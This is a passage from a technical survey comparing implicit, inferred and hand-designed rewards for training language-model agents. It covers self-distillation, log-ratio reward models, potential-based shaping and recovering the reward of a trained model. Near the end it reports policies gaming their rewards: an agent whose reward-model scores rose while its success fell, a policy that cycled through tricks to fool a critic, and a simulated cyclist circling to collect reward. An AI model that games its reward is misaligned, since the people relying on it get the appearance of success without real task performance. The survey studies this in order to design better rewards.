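Adding the two signals is not always safe, since all five of Nguyen and colleagues' failed variants included the outcome reward. Three of them limited the token term to between −0.5 and 0.5, but a term in that range can still reverse the sign of an update. If three of four attempts at a problem succeed, the leave-one-out advantage of a success is $1 - 2/3 \approx 0.33$, and a token term of −0.5 turns it into −0.17. Training would then make that token less likely even though the attempt succeeded.

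As Maniparambil and colleagues describe it, RLSD prevents this by using the teacher only to adjust the size of each token's update, while the outcome alone determines the direction. A bad score can still emphasize the wrong tokens, but it can't turn a reward into a penalty.

A method that only reweights outcome advantages learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because the advantages are then all zero. Written feedback is most valuable in this situation. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on individual programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves, updating the model after each batch of failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. At the start, the teacher usually couldn't solve these problems even with feedback, yet training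 on its scores still moved the student towards a solution. The test covers only nine problems, but a method that depends on the outcome reward could not have started learning on them before the first success.

### Checking the score before training

A larger divergence between teacher and student does not reliably indicate a useful score. Qiu and Agarwal found that adding a solution to the teacher's prompt increased the forward KL divergence almost twice as much when the student used thinking mode as when it answered directly. But training on the direct answers produced the largest lasting gains.

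Nguyen and colleagues compare the scores of right and wrong attempts, which takes little effort and would have given warning of their failure on AIME. Comparing attempts at the same problem is better than pooling all problems, because in a pooled comparison a score can look good just by being higher on easy questions. Maniparambil and colleagues' test is closer to credit assignment, since it measures whether the score changes at the error, but it needs attempts with marked errors.

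The most direct check is to compare estimated advantages with the true ones, as Wentse Chen and colleagues did for RICL in the key-and-door world. Exact advantages are not available for mathematics or code, but one can estimate them for a sample of tokens by playing out several continuations, as IPR does for an agent's actions.

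## Implicit, inferred and hand-designed rewards compared

The methods described so far differ in the evidence they derive rewards from and in what they leave for people to inspect when checking what the training rewarded.

| Method | Source of the signal | Form of the reward | Expert? | Outcome labels? | Live environment? | What is left to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAgent-Implicit | Expert's action against the agent's in the same state | Log-ratio | Yes | No | No | Two policies |
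| StepAgent-Inverse | The same pairs of actions | Discriminator | Yes | No | No | The discriminator |
| InversePRM | Expert's steps against the agent's own attempts | PRM score | Yes | No | Yes | The PRM |
| RARO | Expert's answers against the policy's | Critic's verdict | Yes | No | No | The critic and its written reasons |
| PRIME | The policy's right and wrong answers | Log-ratio | No | Yes | No | The PRM and its reference policy |
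| iStar | The agent's better and worse attempts | Log-ratio | No | Yes, or a judge's ratings | Yes | The PRM and its reference policy |
| Endogenous reward | Logits of one trained model | Calculated from logits | No | No | No | The frozen model |
| Progress advantage | A model before and after RL | Log-ratio | No | No | No | Two checkpoints |
| SDFT | A demonstration in the prompt | Log-ratio | Yes | No | No | Nothing that works without a demonstration |
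| SDPO | Feedback in the prompt | Log-ratio | No | Feedback or outcomes | Yes | The feedback and the changes it caused |
| Answer checker or scoring formula | A rule that people wrote | Designed score | No | It supplies them | For agent tasks | The rule itself |

The entries that read "No" have exceptions. For example, InversePRM presumably needs some measure of success to pick its best policy, and an answer checker filtered some of StepAgent's demonstrations.

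### The same data with two forms of reward

Any language model can serve as an explicit or an implicit reward model, so researchers can compare the two forms directly. The explicit form adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a finished response into a number. The implicit form uses the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the model it started from assign to the response. Both can learn from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

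In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit rewards on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on that dataset and five others. They used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two rewards performed about equally, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, but the gap was modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

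A slightly less accurate reward can still limit how much a policy trained on it improves. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model write new responses, let a reward model rank them, and ran DPO on the ranked pairs. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The two reward models were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, so the gap may not be entirely due to one being explicit and the other implicit.

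In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) controlled the comparison more tightly by using the same starting model, data and loss for each pair of reward models. The table shows how often the reward models picked the better of two responses, averaged over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
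|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit form did much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. But it did ten points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain that result, which makes their paper's title too sweeping. Lin and colleagues may not have found the implicit form better because the unfamiliar datasets they used were mostly chat and summarisation.

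### Why a log-ratio depends on wording

A shopping example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent has to describe a shoe that is good in rain. The reference policy gives "waterproof" and "cheap" a probability of 0.3 each, and "rainproof" and "glittery" 0.2 each. Training on a pair that prefers "waterproof" to "cheap" raises the logit of the first and lowers that of the second, let us say by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards become:

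| Word | Before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterproof | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| cheap | 0.30 | 0.08 | −1.28 |
| rainproof | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| glittery | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.28 |

"Rainproof" means almost the same as the preferred word, "waterproof", but the implicit model gives it the same negative reward as "glittery". The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising the probability of "waterproof" lowered that of "rainproof". An explicit model instead scores a word's internal representation. If the representation of "rainproof" is close to that of "waterproof", its score rises too.

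Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which responses are one token long and training leaves the internal representations unchanged. In this case, the implicit model's accuracy on unseen responses stays at exactly 50%. An explicit model can do better if the representations group similar meanings together.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can even favor the wrong response. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked those sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. Training had lowered the probability of alternatives to the preferred words and raised the probability of alternatives to the rejected ones.

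These experiments scored complete responses, not an agent's individual steps. An agent's clicks usually come from a short list with fixed names, so rewording should matter little for them. It should matter more for search queries and the reasoning an agent writes before acting, which makes up most of its tokens.

### When a separate reward model helps

A separate reward model seems unnecessary in theory, because everything it learns comes from the preference pairs, and a policy could learn the same thing from them directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal case in which reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. DPO and the two-stage procedure then end with the same policy.

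The two-stage procedure was clearly better in their experiments, which used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy directly on the human preference pairs. For the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs picked the best and worst, and they trained the policy on the resulting pairs. The second policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap hardly changed when they used less of the data.

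Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations, such as the extra prompts or the wider range of data that a reward model can use, and found evidence that none fully explains the result. They propose instead that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. If so, the data are enough to learn the reward model but not the policy, and RL only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one of equal size.

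They also tested tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the reward model added about one point. The reward model added nothing when summaries were scored by their word overlap with a reference summary, since a judge would need to know the reference and could then copy it.

This account also fits StepAgent, whose discriminator beat its preference loss by at most 0.7 points. Each of StepAgent's exercises ends after one action, and Swamy and colleagues expect the reward and the policy to be equally hard to learn for a single action. They predict that a separate reward model will help more on long agent tasks, but they did not test any such tasks.

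Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model, although it is also a policy, can learn to tell correct responses from incorrect ones without learning to generate correct ones. They therefore dispute the part of the explanation that attributes its poor judgments to having to learn both. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the model never has to raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$ and the reference policy produces one correct response per billion attempts, the model can achieve this margin while producing fewer than three per billion.

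They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model could not produce a single valid cycle, but it told valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit form.

That disproves the general rule, although a theorem about what a model could learn does not show what models usually learn in training. Cycles are also sequences of the same few labels, so the test contains no paraphrases. Swamy and colleagues' word-overlap result fits both explanations, because attention to exact words helps when the score counts exact words. Each explanation could account for part of the gap.

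Swamy and colleagues also prove that if SPIN used a linear loss, its average update would be identical to supervised fine-tuning. The part of the update that lowers the probability of the model's own outputs would average to zero, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over those outputs. StepAgent-Implicit uses a logistic loss, which weights every pair equally only while all the log-ratios are zero. Its first updates are therefore, on average, further fine-tuning on the expert's actions, and the comparison with the agent's actions affects the average update only as the log-ratios grow.

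### Training the log-ratio on unfinished answers

Another difficulty with the implicit rewards in PRIME and iStar is that training fits only the reward model's totals for whole answers or attempts, but the policy learns from how the model splits each total within the answer or attempt. Many splits fit the limited data about equally well.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that this gap between training and use is the real problem and that the log-ratio itself is sound. Their reward model, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio and the outcome labels but trains on every unfinished answer. For the first $t$ tokens, it calculates the average

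$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

and learns to make it high if the answer turned out right and low if it turned out wrong. Calling the first half of a wrong answer a failure may seem unfair, since the mistake could come later. But the same opening will also occur in answers that succeed, so over many examples the score should reflect how often such openings lead to success. Moving reward from a late token to an early one now changes the scores of all the unfinished answers in between, which gives training a reason to put it in the right place.

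Gao and colleagues trained each reward model on solutions with tagged steps and tested whether it could find the first mistake in solutions with a different layout. The explicit model in the comparison, Q-RM, learns from pairs of answers. The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Base model | Explicit (Q-RM) | Endogenous reward | DPO log-ratio | PRIME's type of PRM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.2 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
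| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.3 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.7 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The explicit model beat both older trained log-ratios on three of the four base models, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' findings about changes in surface form. IPVRM matched or beat the explicit model on all four, so the log-ratio's weakness depends at least partly on the training method. All the trained reward models performed similarly when choosing among complete answers in the familiar layout.

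Better step scores also led to better policies, although the gains were small on the Llama models. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks with outcome rewards alone, 34.4% with PRIME and 36.3% with IPVRM's rewards added. PRIME did slightly worse than outcome rewards alone on both Llama models, so the large gain Cui and colleagues reported for PRIME does not occur with every model.

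IPVRM's reward for a single token is still that token's log-ratio. Gao and colleagues first describe this reward as the change in the predicted chance of success, but later acknowledge that it is not a difference between probabilities. They test IPVRM only on mathematics, not on tasks that involve acting on web pages.

### What each form costs

The papers measure compute against different baselines, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. The large savings, such as the implicit PRM's over Math-Shepherd, come from avoiding extra attempts at the task, whichever form the reward takes. Scoring a response with an implicit reward requires a second set of probabilities, from the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues state that an explicit model takes less compute to train by a factor proportional to the length of the response, because it outputs one number per response instead of one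 per token. That probably overstates the saving, since both models have to process all the tokens. A designed rule takes almost no compute to evaluate unless it has to run a large test suite, but someone has to write it.

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Better training cannot remove the ambiguity in any inferred reward, because different rewards can fit the same expert behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an expert does, and more than one reward can favour the expert's behaviour.

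Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was. One can assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole attempt the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence (the potential is zero once the attempt has ended). Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling, no other addition is safe unless one knows more about the environment.

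In a simple example, an online shop has only a results page and a page for the right sneaker. Buying the sneaker gives a reward of 1 and ends the visit, all other actions give 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The sneaker page has a potential of 2 and the results page a potential of 0.

| Page | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Open the sneaker | 0 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
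| Results | Reload | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sneaker | Buy | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sneaker | Go back | 0 | −2 | 0.81 | −1.19 |

The values include later rewards, assuming the agent acts well from then on. Under both rewards, the best policy opens the sneaker page and buys the sneaker. Shaping lowers both values on that page by 2, so the gap between buying and going back is still 0.19. You could never tell from the agent's behavior which reward it had trained on, but if you read the shaped reward, you would conclude that the agent likes opening pages and dislikes buying.

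The log-ratio behind progress advantage is an example of such shaping. In a deterministic environment it equals $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$, which is the true reward shaped with the value function as the potential and $\gamma = 1$. Training on it in the same environment would therefore favour the same behaviour as training on the true reward, although the rewards for individual steps may be quite different.

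In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with various kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories. Often many rewards fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. They argue that what matters in practice is whether a given use of the reward can tolerate the remaining ambiguity.

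Shaping can leave the best policy unchanged in the same shop, but it may mislead the agent in a new one. Suppose the sneaker is sold out in the new shop, its link leads back to the results, and the learned reward depends only on the page and the action, as a PRM's score does. Clicking the sneaker's link still earns 1.8, so an agent that clicks it forever collects $1.8/(1-0.9) = 18$. Under the original reward, those clicks earn nothing and the agent should try another shop. If the learned reward also depended on the next page, the shaping term for the dead link would be zero and the agent would not get stuck.

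Rescaling the rewards can also change which policy is best. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary RL, but with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference.

More varied behaviour narrows the set of rewards that could explain an expert's choices. Skalse and colleagues discuss earlier findings that data from several tasks reduce this ambiguity. In the shop example, an expert who met the dead link and left at once would rule out the reward of 1.8 for opening it.

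### Recovering the reward of a trained model

An auditor can tolerate little ambiguity in an inferred reward, because they want to know what the training rewarded and not just how to reproduce the behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested how well IRL can identify a training reward that is already known. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

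Their method pairs a non-toxic output of the trained model with a toxic output of the original one. A linear layer on top of the original model learns to score the first above the second, and the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs double. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. (The paper's summary gives the best figure as 85%.)

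These numbers measure agreement with the toxicity labels, not with the reward that trained the models. The recovered rewards agreed with the labels slightly more often than the true reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. In a simpler test with single adjectives, Joselowitz and colleagues compared the recovered and true rewards' rankings and found a correlation of 0.40, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rewards put about 70% of pairs in the same order.

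A bigger problem is that the pairs were chosen by toxicity. A classifier trained on toxic and non-toxic sentences will learn to detect toxicity, whatever the model was trained to do. An auditor who did not already suspect toxicity would have had no reason to choose those pairs. The set-up is not entirely circular, though, because the same procedure did no better than guessing on a badly trained 70-million-parameter model.

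They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of toxic output was 12.4% before RL, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The recovered reward was thus good enough to train the smaller model, but the larger model's result is very weak evidence because even the true reward lowered its chance of toxic output by only 1.5 percentage points.

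The ambiguity showed up as well. The procedure produced 60 reward models, one per pass over the data. Among those that classified well, some mainly gave toxic text low scores and others mainly gave clean text high scores. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, since a practitioner can pick the version that suits the task. That may be true for training, but an auditor using this method can't tell whether the original reward punished toxicity or favoured politeness.

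If the checkpoint from before RL is available, an auditor can skip IRL and compute the log-ratio directly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) does something similar with two base models, Llama and Gemma. It treats the difference between their log-probabilities as a reward and searches the whole vocabulary for the tokens with the highest and lowest rewards. Very rare tokens can have extreme log-ratios even though neither model would ever write them, so the paper weights the log-ratios to keep these tokens from dominating.

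### What people can do with a written rule

A designed reward can be understood by reading its formula. In WebShop, getting the sneaker's colour wrong lowers the score by a quarter. The formula also reveals a weakness before training starts. Buying a shoe that satisfies half the request earns 0.5 and leaving the shop earns nothing, so an agent that can't find the right shoe scores more by buying a wrong one. A customer would prefer that it bought nothing, and a penalty for unsuitable purchases would fix this.

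Adding intermediate rewards by hand is riskier. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace several failures of this kind to rewards that do not come from a potential. With $\gamma = 1$, a potential-based reward adds up to zero around any loop, so the agent gains nothing from it by going in circles. The box-pushing game in the iStar experiments meets this condition, because an agent that pushes a box off its target loses the point it earned for pushing it on.

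A reward can also be correct and still leave out something that matters. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a reward for finishing the task and then examined individual actions. In FrozenLake, the slippery grid, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a multi-turn programming task, unit tests graded the code after each turn. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO by having both versions act 16 times from the same state.

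The trained version chose better actions in 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states. Just after a mistake, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. On the programming task, success rose throughout training while the average quality of single steps fell. The agent became better at repairing errors but not at avoiding them. The agents did finish more tasks, so this isn't reward hacking, but the reward didn't penalize mistakes that the agent repaired in time.

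That is acceptable in a puzzle but dangerous for an agent that sends payments. It also makes the agent depend on having enough turns. GRPO raised the share of FrozenLake tasks solved at least once in eight attempts from 61.6% to 72.4% when the agent had the full number of turns. With a quarter of the turns, the share fell from 30.3% to 28.7%.

Because the rule was known, Zhu and colleagues could fix the problem easily. They varied the turn limit during training, told the agent what it was, and gave no reward for attempts that ran over. The share of tasks solved rose to 37.6% with a quarter of the turns and was 73.5% with all of them. On the programming task, step quality stopped falling. Exact step rewards also helped in FrozenLake when turns were short. On a tool-calling benchmark, where nobody can calculate exact values, two methods with denser step signals did about as well as plain GRPO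 when there were few turns.

StepAgent has almost the reverse weakness, because it gives the agent no practice at recovering from a mistake. Combining its comparisons with a final reward might improve both. Deng and colleagues found small gains from adding the final reward, which is consistent with that, but they did not measure recovery.

### Faults that inferred rewards carry over

A policy can also game an inferred reward. In the AgentPRM run, success fell while the PRM's scores kept rising, and in RARO the policy cycled through tricks that fooled the critic. An inferred reward also picks up faults from its sources. If an expert shopper always buys the most expensive shoe within the price limit, a discriminator will score cheaper ones lower, even though the instruction didn't require an expensive shoe.

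A reward model's faults can also come from its base language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ in how they score words about agency, such as achievement, and words about communion, such as friendship. The log-ratio between the two base models shows matching differences. An explicit reward model trained on carefully chosen preferences may therefore still have some values from its base model, and reading the preference data would not reveal them.

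Correcting an inferred reward takes more work than editing a rule. Someone first has to notice the fault, usually in the agent's behaviour, and then find or write examples that contradict it. In the case of the expensive shoes, these would be demonstrations in which the expert buys a cheaper pair. After retraining the reward model, they have to retest it on the cases it used to get right, because new examples can change its scores for products unrelated to the fault.
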